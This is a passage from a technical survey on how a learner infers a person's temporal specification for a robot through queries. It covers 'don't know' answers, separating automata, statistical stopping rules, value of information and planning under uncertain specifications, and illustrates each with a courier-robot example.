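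When a learner has a finite list of candidates, "don't know" rules none of them out, so the learner looks for another trace that separates the same candidates. If the owner accepts "g" but can't decide about "c, h, g", candidates 1 and 3 both remain, and the learner can ask about "h, g" instead. If the owner can't decide about any trace with a hazard, no label the owner can give will separate the two.

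When the person can answer "don't know", the goal of learning an automaton changes. The traces fall into three groups: those the person accepts, those they reject, and those they have no answer for. An automaton *separates* the first two groups if it accepts everything in the first and rejects everything in the second, whatever it does with the third. The learner looks for a smallest separating automaton. Instead of an equivalence query, it asks a *validity query*, in which the person objects only if the proposed automaton is wrong about a trace they have an answer for.

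The smallest separating automaton can be much simpler than an exact description. In *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager use a teacher who accepts traces with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, rejects every trace of odd length, and has no answer for the rest. Describing the accepted traces exactly takes four states. A two-state machine that tracks only whether the length is even or odd separates the accepted traces from the rejected ones. The learner finds it with six labels and two validity queries.

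There may also be several smallest machines. Suppose the courier's owner rejects runs that cross a hazard before first reaching the goal, but has no answer for hazards on the way home. One three-state machine forbids those hazards and another allows them. Laumen and colleagues treat "don't know" and "don't care" as the same answer. If the owner doesn't care, either machine will do. But if the owner hasn't thought about the journey home, the learner's choice could be wrong, and the learner can't tell from the answers which machine to prefer.

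### Where the exponential bound comes from

L* and L# build a machine by working out which partial traces lead to the same state. Missing answers make this ambiguous. The owner's answers after "g, h" are all "don't know", so this partial trace could lead to the same state as "g" or as "h", although "g" and "h" lead to different states. With many such gaps, the learner has to search for a combination of choices that works. Deciding whether a separating automaton with a given number of states exists is NP-hard, even when the learner has complete descriptions of the accepted and rejected traces.

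Laumen and colleagues handle this with a constraint solver:

1. The learner stores all answers in a tree, as L# does, and keeps a set of partial traces that the labels have shown to lead to different states.
2. It asks about extensions of these traces, and about continuations that could show which known state a partial trace leads to.
3. When it runs out of useful questions, the solver looks for a machine with *n* states that fits every yes and no. If none exists, the learner increases *n* by one.
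4. If the solver finds a machine, the learner proposes it in a validity query. A counterexample goes into the tree, and the learner continues.

The learner allows more states only after it has ruled out every smaller machine, so the final machine is as small as possible. Laumen and colleagues prove that the learner needs at most 2^((*k* − 1 + o(1))*N* log *N*) validity queries and on the order of *kN* × 2^(*kN* log *N*) labels. Here *k* is the number of letters, *N* is the number of states in the smallest separating machine, and o(1) is a term that goes to zero as *N* grows.

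With a perfect teacher, every counterexample leads L# to at least one new state, so the number of equivalence queries can't exceed the number of states. Here, the labels that would reveal the new state may all be "don't know", so a counterexample is only certain to rule out the proposed machine and any others that express the same rule. The proof therefore has to allow for one validity query for every rule that *N* states can express, which is why the bound is exponential. For three states and three letters there are up to about 79,000 such rules, whereas a perfect teacher would judge at most three machines. The bound on labels is larger still, because the learner may extend each of up to *kN* partial traces with every continuation it has found useful.

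This is an upper bound, and a different way of choosing proposals avoids the exponential number of validity queries. The learner could propose one large machine that classifies each trace the way most of the machines that fit the labels do. Any counterexample would then rule out at least half of those machines. For three states and three letters, the learner would need at most 17 validity queries. But the proposed machine could need a separate state for every combination of the smaller machines' states, which would make it far too large for a person to check.

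Moeller and colleagues adapted L* to the same two kinds of query in 2023. Laumen and colleagues compared their own newer learner with it on 1,900 problems based on random automata with 4 to 23 states and two letters. The simulated teacher could label only 20 random traces of 30 steps and their beginnings, at most 601 traces, and answered "don't know" to everything else. Within 200 seconds per problem, the new learner solved 1,805 problems and the older one 1,073. On the 95 problems with 23 states, the new learner solved 54 and the older one 4. The new learner also asked fewer questions of both kinds, but on most problems the solver took over 95% of its running time.

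Both learners rely on validity queries, which require a person to check a whole machine. When the person's answers were complete, a learner that knew a limit on the number of states could replace that check with a finite set of test traces. This no longer works when the person can say "don't know". The courier's owner might answer "don't know" about hazards after arrival until the robot crosses fifty of them, and then object. The three-state machine that forbids such hazards fits all the owner's answers and the one that allows them doesn't, but only traces of more than fifty steps show the difference. Another owner might not object until the robot crosses a thousand, so no finite set of tests is long enough for every owner.

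## Stopping when the specification is known well enough

If the courier's owner might object to the fifty-first hazard or only to the thousand-and-first, no finite set of labels can prove that the learner has the right specification. The learner still has to stop asking at some point. It can stop when no rival candidate is left, when its hypothesis has passed enough tests on random traces, or when one candidate is probable enough. All three stopping rules depend only on what the learner knows about the specification, not on what the robot will do with it. Each gives a guarantee that holds only under an assumption the learner usually can't check.

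### Exhausting the candidates

Roy and Huang's learner stops when it can't find a trace that separates its hypothesis from any remaining candidate. The hypothesis is then certain to be right only if the answers are correct, the search for separating traces is complete, and the target is in the class. In the grid worlds, the program searches runs of up to 30 actions and skips a candidate if it reaches that limit without a decision, so it could miss one that differs from the hypothesis only on longer runs. A complete search afterwards showed that this did not affect any results.

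It is harder to know whether the target is in the class. Suppose the owner tolerates one hazard per trip but not two, a rule that isn't among the courier's four candidates. The owner accepts "g" and "c, h, g", so only candidate 1 fits, and the learner stops with "reach the goal", which allows any number of hazards. Any pair of answers about these two traces would fit one of the four candidates, so the learner gets no warning. The trace "h, h, g" would expose the mistake, but the learner won't show it, because the one remaining candidate already predicts a yes. Exhaustion uses questions only where candidates disagree, so it can miss any mistake that all the candidates share.

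With a larger class, the answers sometimes contradict every candidate, which shows that the learner must widen the class. But a contradiction isn't guaranteed. Wrong hints misled Roy and Huang's learner because it left a restricted class only after a contradiction.

The alternative is to widen the class by size whether or not there is a contradiction. Shah and colleagues suggest looking for the smallest size at which exactly one candidate fits. On its own, this rule can stop too early. Suppose the owner accepts "g" and "c, g" and rejects "c" and "h". No formula of size 1 fits. At size 2, a formula has one event, negated or not, with one temporal operator in front of it, and only "eventually g" fits. But the owner may also forbid hazards, which these answers can't reveal because none of the four traces contains both a hazard and the goal. Shah and colleagues therefore add an equivalence query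 to confirm the result, and note that in practice people approximate such queries with sampling or systematic tests.

Roy and Huang's learner instead continues to a fixed size limit even if a small formula fits everything. When it stops, either the hypothesis is right or the person's rule needs a formula larger than the limit. Raising the limit requires few extra labels from the person. In their largest runs, the list of formulas grew about sevenfold with each unit of size. Three more units would make the list over 300 times as long, but would take only about eight more labels if the traces split the candidates evenly, because each label would halve the list. Computing power is therefore likely to restrict the formula size before the number of labels does.

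### Testing on random traces

Sampled testing doesn't need a candidate class. The learner fixes its hypothesis, draws new traces at random, and asks the person to label them. The *error* of the hypothesis is the probability that it disagrees with the person about a trace drawn in this way. If the person agrees with the hypothesis about all *P* traces, the error is probably small:

1. If the error is *e*, one test passes with probability 1 − *e*. The tests are independent, so all *P* pass with probability (1 − *e*)^P.
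2. Since 1 − *e* is never more than exp(−*e*), this probability is at most exp(−*eP*).
3. If *e* is above ln(1/δ)/*P*, then exp(−*eP*) is below δ.

A hypothesis with an error above ln(1/δ)/*P* therefore has less than a δ chance of passing all *P* tests. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Passing 60 tests without a failure then bounds the error at 5%, and labeling them takes ten minutes at ten seconds per label. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 tests, which take over eight hours to label.

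The 95% describes how reliably the test rejects bad hypotheses, not the probability that a hypothesis that passes is good. If a learner submitted 100 hypotheses with errors just above 5%, about five would pass even though all 100 are bad.

The traces must also be new, because a hypothesis always fits the labels used to choose it. With a million candidates, a bad one could easily fit 60 labels by luck. To bound the error of whichever candidate fits, the learner has to account for all million. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(1,000,000) + ln(1/δ), or 16.8, so a 5% bound takes about 336 labels instead of 60.

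A learner with a list of candidates can get this kind of bound without asking the person for every label. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, draw a random sample of inputs and treat two programs as the same if they agree on the whole sample. For temporal rules, the learner could draw 16,800 traces, work out how every candidate labels them, and ask only about traces on which the remaining candidates disagree. Once the remaining candidates agree on the whole sample, the learner knows how the person would label every trace in it. With a million candidates, this bounds the error by 0.1% at 95% confidence, and could take as few as 20 labels if each question splits the remaining candidates evenly. The saving depends on the person's rule being among the candidates, which ordinary testing doesn't assume.

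Both methods assume correct labels, and a longer test is more likely to include a mislabeled trace. If the person mislabels 2% of traces, a perfect hypothesis passes a 60-trace test only 30% of the time and almost never passes a 3,000-trace test. Even with one mistake per thousand labels, it would fail the longer test 95% of the time. The learner therefore has to check whether a failure came from a labeling mistake before it changes its hypothesis.

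### Angluin's growing batches

Angluin proposed replacing each equivalence query in L* with a batch of random tests. When a test fails, its trace is the counterexample that L* would otherwise get from the equivalence query. The learner may go through several hypotheses, and it could accept a bad one after any batch, so if every batch had 60 tests, the total risk would grow with each round.

Angluin's solution is to make each batch larger than the one before. For an error bound ε, round *i* uses

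*q*ᵢ = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)

tests, rounded up. This gives a bad hypothesis at most a δ/2 chance of passing in round 1, δ/4 in round 2, δ/8 in round 3, and so on. These chances never add up to more than δ, however many rounds there are. At 95% confidence, five rounds take at most these numbers of labels:

| Round | Error at most 5% | Error at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 3,689 |
| 2 | 88 | 4,383 |
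| 3 | 102 | 5,076 |
| 4 | 116 | 5,769 |
| 5 | 130 | 6,462 |
| Total | 510 | 25,379 |

The actual number is usually lower, because a batch ends at the first disagreement. A hypothesis that misclassifies one trace in five fails after five tests on average. If the first four hypotheses are that bad and the fifth is right, the total for the 5% column is about 150 labels, 130 of which confirm the fifth hypothesis. If the number of rounds is known in advance to be at most five, the learner can divide the risk equally among them and use 93 tests per round, for a total of at most 465.

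### Rare events and the choice of tests

A low error on random runs can hide a serious mistake. Suppose one random run in a thousand crosses a hazard. The owner forbids hazards, but the learner's hypothesis is "reach the goal". Its error is at most 0.1%, and it has a 94% chance of passing 60 random tests. If the shortest route crosses a hazard, the robot may take that route on every trip, making all its runs unacceptable even though the error bound is correct. The bound applies to random runs, but the robot chooses its runs using the mistaken hypothesis. This is probably why 60 random tests caught only 3 of the 135 wrong formulas in Roy and Huang's environments.

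The one-trace family shows that a learner can have a low error and still know little about the rule. Angluin considers the version in which exactly one route is acceptable. The learner asks the person about a modest number of random routes and, if the person rejects them all, guesses that some route it hasn't seen is the acceptable one. With ten junctions and all routes equally likely, a wrong guess misclassifies only two of the 1,024 routes, an error of 0.2%, but a robot that follows the guess takes a route the person rejects.

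Long traces can be rare too. Roy and Huang's free test traces had random lengths averaging five steps, and only one or two in a hundred exceeded 20 steps. Tests like these would seldom reveal a rule that matters only late in a run, such as a limit on the number of deliveries in a day.

The designers can choose a test distribution that includes rare events more often. If half the test traces include a hazard and the hypothesis wrongly ignores hazards, five tests have about a 97% chance of catching the mistake. But an overall error of at most ε allows an error of up to ε/*w* on a kind of trace that makes up a fraction *w* of the tests. With ten equally common kinds, bounding the error by 5% on each takes about 600 tests. This is still far fewer than the 3,000 random runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing even one hazard, but the approach works only if the designers think of including hazards.

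Another option is to test runs the robot would make under its current hypothesis. Sixty approvals then show, at 95% confidence, that the owner would reject at most 5% of the robot's runs. But these tests can't reveal that the hypothesis is too strict, because the robot never shows a run its hypothesis forbids. The result also no longer applies if the robot changes its hypothesis or moves to a different building.

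Chan and Cotterell generated their test inputs by prompting a language model with example inputs. They checked the final programs with a tool that searches for inputs on which a program fails, and they note that it may find failures on inputs the language model would rarely generate. Building the sample from one example instead of ten changed accuracy by at most two percentage points for five of their six models. The exact choice of examples therefore mattered little in that comparison, although all the samples came from the same kind of prompt.

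Test suites designed to expose extra states exercise every transition of the hypothesis, including those a random run would rarely use. For three states and three letters, about 27 designed tests prove the hypothesis correct if the person's rule needs no more than three states, while 27 random tests bound the error only at 11%. But the designed suite soon becomes too large if the limit allows more states than the hypothesis has. Random tests need no such limit, so only they work when nobody can say how complicated the person's rule might be.

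### Stopping when one candidate is probable enough

A learner that gives each candidate a probability can stop once one of them passes a threshold, such as 95%. If the initial probabilities, called the *prior*, are accurate, the final probability is the chance that the chosen candidate is right. Chan and Cotterell prove this for their learner, which stops when a group of programs that agree on the whole sample has more than half the total probability. The learner can check the threshold after every answer and doesn't need growing batches, because the calculation already accounts for all the answers so far.

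The result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose three learners use a threshold of 85% and begin by asking about "g", which the owner accepts. This rules out candidates 2 and 4, leaving candidate 1 ("reach the goal") and candidate 3 ("reach the goal and never cross a hazard").

| Prior for candidates 1, 2, 3, 4 | Candidate 1 after the answer | Candidate 3 after the answer | What the learner does |
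|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Asks another question |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.875 | 0.125 | Stops with "reach the goal" |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.875 | Stops with "never cross a hazard" |

The same answer from the same owner leads to opposite conclusions about hazards. When answers are always correct, they only remove candidates and don't change the relative probabilities of those that remain. Under the second prior, candidate 1 starts out seven times as likely as candidate 3 and stays so until the learner asks about a trace that separates them. Chan and Cotterell similarly prove that, with their threshold, the learner returns a wrong group exactly when a group with a higher prior than the correct one also fits every answer.

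If owners hold the four rules in the proportions of the second prior, that learner is right 90% of the time and needs 1.2 labels on average, compared with 1.5 for the best strategy that is always right. But the errors all fall on owners who forbid hazards and don't require charging, and every one of them gets a robot that may cross hazards. If the four rules are equally common, the learner is wrong a quarter of the time, and still reports 87.5% confidence in those cases. Asking about "h, g" first would prevent this mistake, because the answer would immediately separate candidate 1 from the others.

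If answers are correct and all candidates start out equally likely, a threshold above one half saves no questions. While two or more candidates remain, none can have more than half the probability, so the learner stops only when one is left. With correct answers, the threshold can save questions only if some candidates start out more likely than others.

Wrong answers make a low threshold riskier. In the earlier example with a 20% error rate, the owner's mistake about "c, h, g" raised the probability of candidate 1 to 64%, so a learner with a threshold of one half would have stopped with the wrong rule.

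Some learners measure the spread of the whole belief instead. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the belief's *entropy*, the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all candidates. The entropy is 2 bits for the courier's four equally likely rules and falls to zero when only one candidate remains. A learner can stop when the entropy falls below a chosen level. If it is below 0.47 bits, some candidate must have a probability of at least 90%.

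Entropy and the highest probability can give different rankings of how close two beliefs are to certainty. If one candidate rule has 90% and a thousand others share the remaining 10% equally, the entropy is about 1.5 bits. If two candidates have 50% each, it is 1 bit. A learner that stops below 1.2 bits would therefore stop when two rules are equally likely but keep asking when one rule is 90% likely. The highest probability is the more direct measure for deciding whether to trust a single rule.

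### How well priors work in practice

Chan and Cotterell's prior comes from a language model, which generates programs to fit the examples so far. They tested six openly available models from 2024 and 2025, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,114 Python functions. Depending on the model, 34% to 63% of runs ended with a wrong program, and in another 13% to 49% none of the generated programs fitted the examples. For every model, the group with the most initial probability was correct far less often than its probability suggested, which is evidence that the priors were bad. The rate of wrong programs alone doesn't show this, since a threshold of one half allows almost half of all runs to be wrong even with a perfect prior.

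The method still did better than the benchmark's standard agent, which lets the language model choose the questions and stop when it is confident. Accuracy rose for five of the six models, by up to 22 percentage points. The two methods also chose their questions differently, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the stopping rule. The programs map inputs to outputs, and a prior over temporal rules might be better or worse calibrated than one over such programs.

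*Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner called EpsSy that limits its chance of returning a wrong program. The designers choose an error limit ε, and the learner repeatedly samples programs from its probability distribution over possible programs. It stops if at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the samples behave identically, which is 97.5% when ε is 5%.

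EpsSy can also stop when a favoured program has matched the person's answers to enough test questions. A separate program recommends the favourite, and the learner looks for a question on which at least half of the sampled programs that differ from the favourite would give another answer. A wrong favourite matches the person's answer to each such question about half the time, so it has roughly a 3% chance of matching five in a row. If an answer contradicts the favourite, the learner picks a new one and restarts the count. A poor recommendation therefore leads to extra questions but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

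The proof has to allow for sampling error and for many chances to stop, so it requires more than log₁.₅(2β/ε) challenges, where β is the largest number of questions the learner may ask and ε is the error limit. With 20 questions and a 5% limit, the learner needs 17 challenges, which leaves little room to stop early. The guarantee also assumes that the target comes from the prior.

The experiments covered 166 problems in program repair and text editing, with a simulated user. EpsSy returned a wrong program in 0.6% of cases. Ji and colleagues compared the number of questions a random strategy needed with the numbers needed by EpsSy and by a version that stops only when no ambiguity remains. Based on those comparisons, allowing errors saved about 10% of the questions in program repair and 16% in text editing. The saving was modest because most of the questions were needed to find the right program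 in the first place.

### When the hypothesis stops changing

Many learners in other fields use simpler stopping criteria. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, lists small gains on a validation set, stable predictions and low uncertainty. A validation set requires extra labels, as *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) points out, so a count of questions should include them. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) proposes stopping when the examples that the learner selects no longer seem informative to the model. The design in *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) accepts the top-ranked program when no further question seems likely to be effective.

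Stability is the easiest of these signs to check. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026) estimates how often a rare failure occurs and stops when its recent estimates, for example the last three, are close enough together. Similarly, a specification learner could stop when its hypothesis has stayed the same through a certain number of consecutive answers. This is reasonable if each answer had a good chance of refuting a wrong hypothesis, as answers to EpsSy's challenges do. Otherwise stability may mean very little. In the one-trace family, for example, a learner whose hypothesis is "no route is acceptable" can receive the answer "no" 1,000 times in a row and still be wrong.

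## Stopping when further answers would not change what the agent does

A robot about to make a delivery has to choose a run, and it can often choose well without knowing the whole specification. Another question is worth asking only if some answer would change that choice and the expected improvement outweighs the burden of interrupting the person. This stopping rule depends on the robot's options and how serious mistakes would be, as well as on which candidate specifications remain.

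### What a question is worth

The *value of a question* is the expected cost of the best plan now, minus the expected cost of the best plan after the answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this quantity to decide when a language-model agent should ask its user something, and credit the idea to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961. In terms of costs, the calculation goes as follows:

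1. For each plan, the agent averages the cost over the remaining candidates, weighted by their probabilities. The lowest average is the cost of acting now.
2. For each possible answer, it updates the probabilities and finds the lowest average cost again.
3. It averages the results of step 2, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts this from the cost of acting now.

If *a* stands for a plan and *y* for an answer, then

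value = min over *a* of E[cost(*a*)] − Σ P(*y*) × min over *a* of E[cost(*a*) given *y*].

A question's value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and stops when no question is worth that burden.

Suppose only two of the courier's candidates are left: "reach the goal" (candidate 1) and "charge before reaching the goal" (candidate 2). Going straight to the goal costs 10, charging first costs 14, and a violation adds 50. Let *p* be the probability that the owner requires charging. The direct run has an expected cost of 10 + 50*p*, while charging first costs 14 under either candidate, so the robot should charge first if *p* is above 8%. A label for the direct run would show which candidate is correct. The robot would then charge first only if required, which lowers the expected cost to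 10 + 4*p*.

| Probability that charging is required | Best plan now | Expected cost now | Expected cost after the answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | direct | 10.50 | 10.04 | 0.46 |
| 5% | direct | 12.50 | 10.20 | 2.30 |
| 8% | either | 14.00 | 10.32 | 3.68 |
| 25% | charge first | 14.00 | 11.00 | 3.00 |
| 50% | charge first | 14.00 | 12.00 | 2.00 |
| 75% | charge first | 14.00 | 13.00 | 1.00 |
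| 90% | charge first | 14.00 | 13.60 | 0.40 |

The value of asking is 46*p* when *p* is at most 8% and 4(1 − *p*) when it is higher. It peaks at 8%, where the choice between plans is closest, rather than at 50%, where the rule is most uncertain. If asking a question subtracts 1 from this value, the robot should ask only when *p* is between about 2% and 75%. Below that range, it should take the small risk. Above it, the robot should charge, because the answer would probably confirm that plan.

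A learner that measures information alone would rank the rows differently, because the answer provides 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 0.4 bits at 8%. The table-setting robot of Shah and colleagues chose its questions by uncertainty alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, although its agent is supposed to ask only when asking should improve its later actions.

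The answer here can't be worth more than 4, the cost of the detour, however serious the violation, because the robot can always charge to be safe. If a violation cost 500, the value would still peak at just under 4, but at a probability of 0.8%. If a violation cost only 5, the value would never exceed 0.8, so the robot would never ask at a price of 1. Repetition matters more than the severity of the violation. If the robot will make the same trip 100 times and get no other feedback, one answer improves all of them, and asking is worthwhile at any probability between 0.02% and 99.75%.

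Dong and colleagues tested the rule on flight recommendations, online shopping and two versions of Twenty Questions. The agent had to identify an animal in one version and a disease in the other, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. With a fixed confidence threshold, an agent would stop at the same confidence in both. The value-based agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It got its probabilities by asking the language model for them, so an overconfident model would lead it to undervalue its questions.

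### Looking one question ahead

Dong and colleagues' agent evaluates each question as if it were the last. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton explain in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013, first published in 1991) that this shortcut is common because an exact calculation has to consider every possible sequence of questions, and there are usually far too many of them.

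The shortcut can make an agent stop too early. Suppose all four of the courier's candidates are equally likely, so each restriction has a 50% chance of applying. The robot has only two plans. The direct run, "h, g", costs 10 and is acceptable only if neither restriction applies. The cautious run, "c, g", costs 14 and is acceptable under all four candidates. The direct run has an expected cost of 47.5, so the cautious run is better.

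If the robot asks about one restriction at a time, by showing "g" or "c, h, g", a single answer has no value. Even if the owner says that charging isn't required, there is still a 50% chance that hazards are forbidden. The direct run then has an expected cost of 35, so the robot stays with the cautious one. Two answers together are worth 1, because there is a 25% chance that neither restriction applies, in which case the robot saves 4. An agent that looks only one question ahead calculates that neither question has any value, so it stops immediately, however small the cost of asking.

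Here the robot can avoid the problem by asking about "h, g", the run it would like to make. Only candidate 1 accepts that run, so one label is worth the full 1. More generally, if the current plan is certain to be acceptable, a label for any lower-cost run that might be acceptable has some value, because a "yes" lets the robot switch. But a single label may be worth less than its price even when a series of labels would be worthwhile. Suppose the owner permits exactly one of four shortcuts, each equally likely, and a permitted shortcut costs 10 instead of 14. The first label has a 25% chance of saving 4, so it is worth 1. If each label has a price of 1.2, a robot that considers only the next label wouldn't ask. Yet finding the right shortcut saves 4 and takes 2.25 labels on average, for an average total price of 2.7.

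Wrong answers cause the same difficulty. In the example with two candidates, suppose charging has a 50% chance of being required and the owner's answers are wrong 20% of the time. If the owner says charging isn't required, the probability that it is required falls only to 20%. That is still above 8%, so the robot charges anyway and one answer is worth nothing. If the errors are independent, two answers that charging isn't required lower the probability to 5.9%, and the robot takes the direct run.

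Economists have studied this pattern since Radner and Stiglitz described it in 1984. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) explains that a little information may be worth nothing if it moves the agent's beliefs too little to change the best decision. He also shows that the effect depends on how one measures information, and that under one natural measure even a little is worth something. A robot gets its information in whole questions, so it can't choose a more favorable measure.

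A better approach is to evaluate sets of questions. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) lets one step of the calculation include several measurements. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) go further and calculate exactly the best questioning strategy for a search-and-rescue drone that doesn't know whether it can pass obstacles such as smoke or a net. The drone lists the paths that could be best and ignores any obstacle that affects none of them. It then works out which set of obstacles to ask about next, and what to ask after each possible reply, until only one path remains.

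Fang and colleagues assign a penalty to each interruption and a further penalty to each obstacle it covers, so it helps to combine questions. For the courier's two restrictions, suppose the penalty is 0.6 per interruption and 0.1 per question. Asking both questions at once carries a total penalty of 0.8, less than the 1 they are worth. Asking them separately, with the second only if it could still matter, carries an average penalty of 1.05, so it isn't worthwhile.

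They report that their strategy reduced the burden of interaction by 51.9% compared with the baselines, while the drone completed every task. The exact calculation is practical only for a few obstacles, since ten give about 59,000 possible states of knowledge and twenty give about 3.5 billion. The drone also doesn't weigh the burden of questions against the length of the path, so it would interrupt someone to choose between two paths that differ by a second.

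### Stopping when one plan suits every remaining candidate

*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses a simpler criterion. The *decision region* of a plan is the set of candidates under which the plan would succeed. Regions can overlap, since several plans may succeed under the same candidate. The agent stops once all the remaining candidates lie in one region, even if it can't tell which candidate is right.

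If success only means that the run is acceptable, the robot doesn't need to ask any questions, because the region of "c, g" contains all four of the courier's candidates. If the designers also require that the robot not take a detour of 4 when the direct run is acceptable, the region of the direct run "h, g" contains candidate 1, and the region of "c, g" contains the other three. One label for "h, g" then leaves all the remaining candidates in one region whatever the answer, whereas identifying the rule can take two labels.

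The saving can be much larger. Suppose the owner may have forbidden any combination of ten areas in a building. There are then 1,024 candidate rules, and identifying the right one takes ten labels. But if the robot's preferred route passes through only one of those areas, and another route avoids them all, one label is enough to choose between the routes. Decision regions save no labels when exactly one of 1,024 routes is acceptable, because each candidate then needs a different plan.

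Javdani and colleagues choose questions by looking for conflicts, which are groups of candidates that no single plan suits. An answer resolves a conflict if it rules out any member of the group, and the agent asks the question that it expects to resolve the most conflicts, weighted by probability. Looking only at pairs isn't always enough, since any two of three candidates may share a plan while no plan suits all three. If *k* is the size of the groups and *p* the probability of the least likely candidate, the method asks on average at most *k* ln(1/*p*) + 1 times as many questions as the best possible strategy. With a million equally likely candidates and *k* = 4, the factor is about 56.

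They tested it with simulated users searching a collection of 1,682 films. The learner showed two films at a time, the user picked the one closer to the film they had in mind, and the search ended when all the remaining films belonged to one category. With eight overlapping categories, the average number of questions was:

| How the learner chose questions | Average number |
|---|---|
| To resolve conflicts between categories | 6.7 |
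| To identify the film, stopping at one category | 8.5 |
| By value of information, one question ahead | 10.3 |

Identifying the exact film takes at least log₂ 1,682 ≈ 10.7 questions on average. The stopping rule alone therefore saved about two questions, and choosing questions to suit it saved about two more. Looking one question ahead took only slightly fewer questions than the minimum for identifying the film. In a second experiment, where a robot arm located a button by touch, looking one question ahead did about as well as Javdani and colleagues' method, probably because two or three touches were usually enough.

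The method assumes correct answers, and its computing time can grow exponentially with *k*. A robot may have thousands of possible runs, so the designers would have to group them into a few plans first.

### Choosing a run while candidates remain

When the agent stops, it may still hold several candidates. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, propose four criteria for acting on such a belief:

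- *Most likely* tries to satisfy the single most probable formula.
- *Maximum coverage* tries to satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- *Minimum regret* tries to satisfy formulas with the highest total probability. In decision theory, "regret" usually means the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight, but here the criterion just maximises the chance that the run is acceptable.
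- *Chance constraint* keeps the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, drops the rest, and applies minimum regret to those it has kept.

Suppose the courier gives candidates 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and has four possible runs.

| Run | Cost | Candidates that accept it | Chance that it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "h, g" | 10 | 1 | 40% |
| "g" | 11 | 1, 3 | 70% |
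| "c, h, g" | 13 | 1, 2 | 60% |
| "c, g" | 14 | all | 100% |

The criteria ignore costs, so the robot breaks ties by taking the lowest-cost run. Under the most-likely criterion, it considers only candidate 1 and takes "h, g", which has a 60% chance of breaking the owner's rule. Under either maximum coverage or minimum regret, it takes "c, g". Under a chance constraint with δ = 0.3, it keeps candidates 1 and 3 and takes "g". With δ = 0.1, it also keeps candidate 2 and takes "c, g", the only run that satisfies all three.

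If violations again cost 50, "c, g" has the lowest expected cost, 14, followed by "g" at 26. Asking for a label for "g" costs 1 and saves 2.1 on average, because 70% of the time the robot can then take that run instead. Either answer leaves two candidates, and telling them apart would save less than 0.7 on average, so the robot stops. Its expected cost, including the question, is 12.9, compared with 14 if it asks nothing and 13.3 if it uses two labels to identify the rule.

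Coverage and minimum regret can favour different runs when no run satisfies every formula. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulated examples, two formulas with probabilities of 5% and 15% forbid visiting a place, and a third, with 80%, requires it. The agent that maximised coverage satisfied the two unlikely formulas and ignored the third. The minimum-regret agent did the opposite. Shah and colleagues recommend coverage when the formulas come from different experts whose wishes all count, and minimum regret when the agent has inferred them from demonstrations.

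Another comparison of the criteria used a task with eight objects to place on a dinner table. The belief came from 30 demonstrations and contained 25 formulas, and the true formula ranked fourth in probability. The most probable formula lacked one of the real ordering requirements. Each policy was run 20 times on a robot and 20,000 times in simulation.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Violations on the robot | Violations in simulation | Different orders in simulation |
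|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constraint, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constraint, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

Acting on the most probable formula broke the real rule in about half of the simulated runs. Adding the next two formulas almost eliminated the violations, because the set still contained the true requirements even though it didn't contain the true formula. Shah and colleagues describe the number of different orders a policy uses as a sign of creativity, and the more cautious policies used fewer. The policy that used only the most probable formula produced over 10,000 orders, but this exaggerates its creativity because only 6,720 orders are correct.

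### When no run satisfies every candidate

A run that satisfies all the remaining candidates is acceptable whichever one is right, so the agent doesn't need probabilities to justify it. But such a run may include a lot of unnecessary work. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, the person wants the agent to visit one of three places, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent visits all three every time under maximum coverage or minimum regret.

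Such a run may not exist. If the only road from the charger to the goal crosses a hazard, the courier can't use "c, g", and no run satisfies both candidate 2 and candidate 3. Minimum regret then selects "g", which has a 30% chance of a violation. A chance constraint with δ = 0.1 also selects "g", because the criterion only scores runs against the formulas it has kept and doesn't enforce the limit on risk. To enforce that limit, the designers have to check the chosen run separately and have the robot ask or refuse when the risk is too high.

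Conflicts are more common in large classes. If the candidates include every LTLf formula, then for any run the person hasn't labelled, some formula fits all the labels but rejects that run. The only runs that every remaining candidate accepts are therefore the ones the person has already approved. A robot that must be certain that a run is acceptable can repeat those runs but has to ask about every new one. To try a new run without asking, it needs a smaller class or has to accept some risk.

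Finding a run that satisfies many formulas also takes computing power. Shah and colleagues combine the formulas into one automaton, whose size can grow exponentially with the number of formulas. Their 25 formulas produced an automaton with 3,025 states, or 774,400 when combined with the possible states of the table. Keeping only the four most probable formulas reduced the automaton from 3,025 states to 449.

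### When the probabilities and costs are guesses

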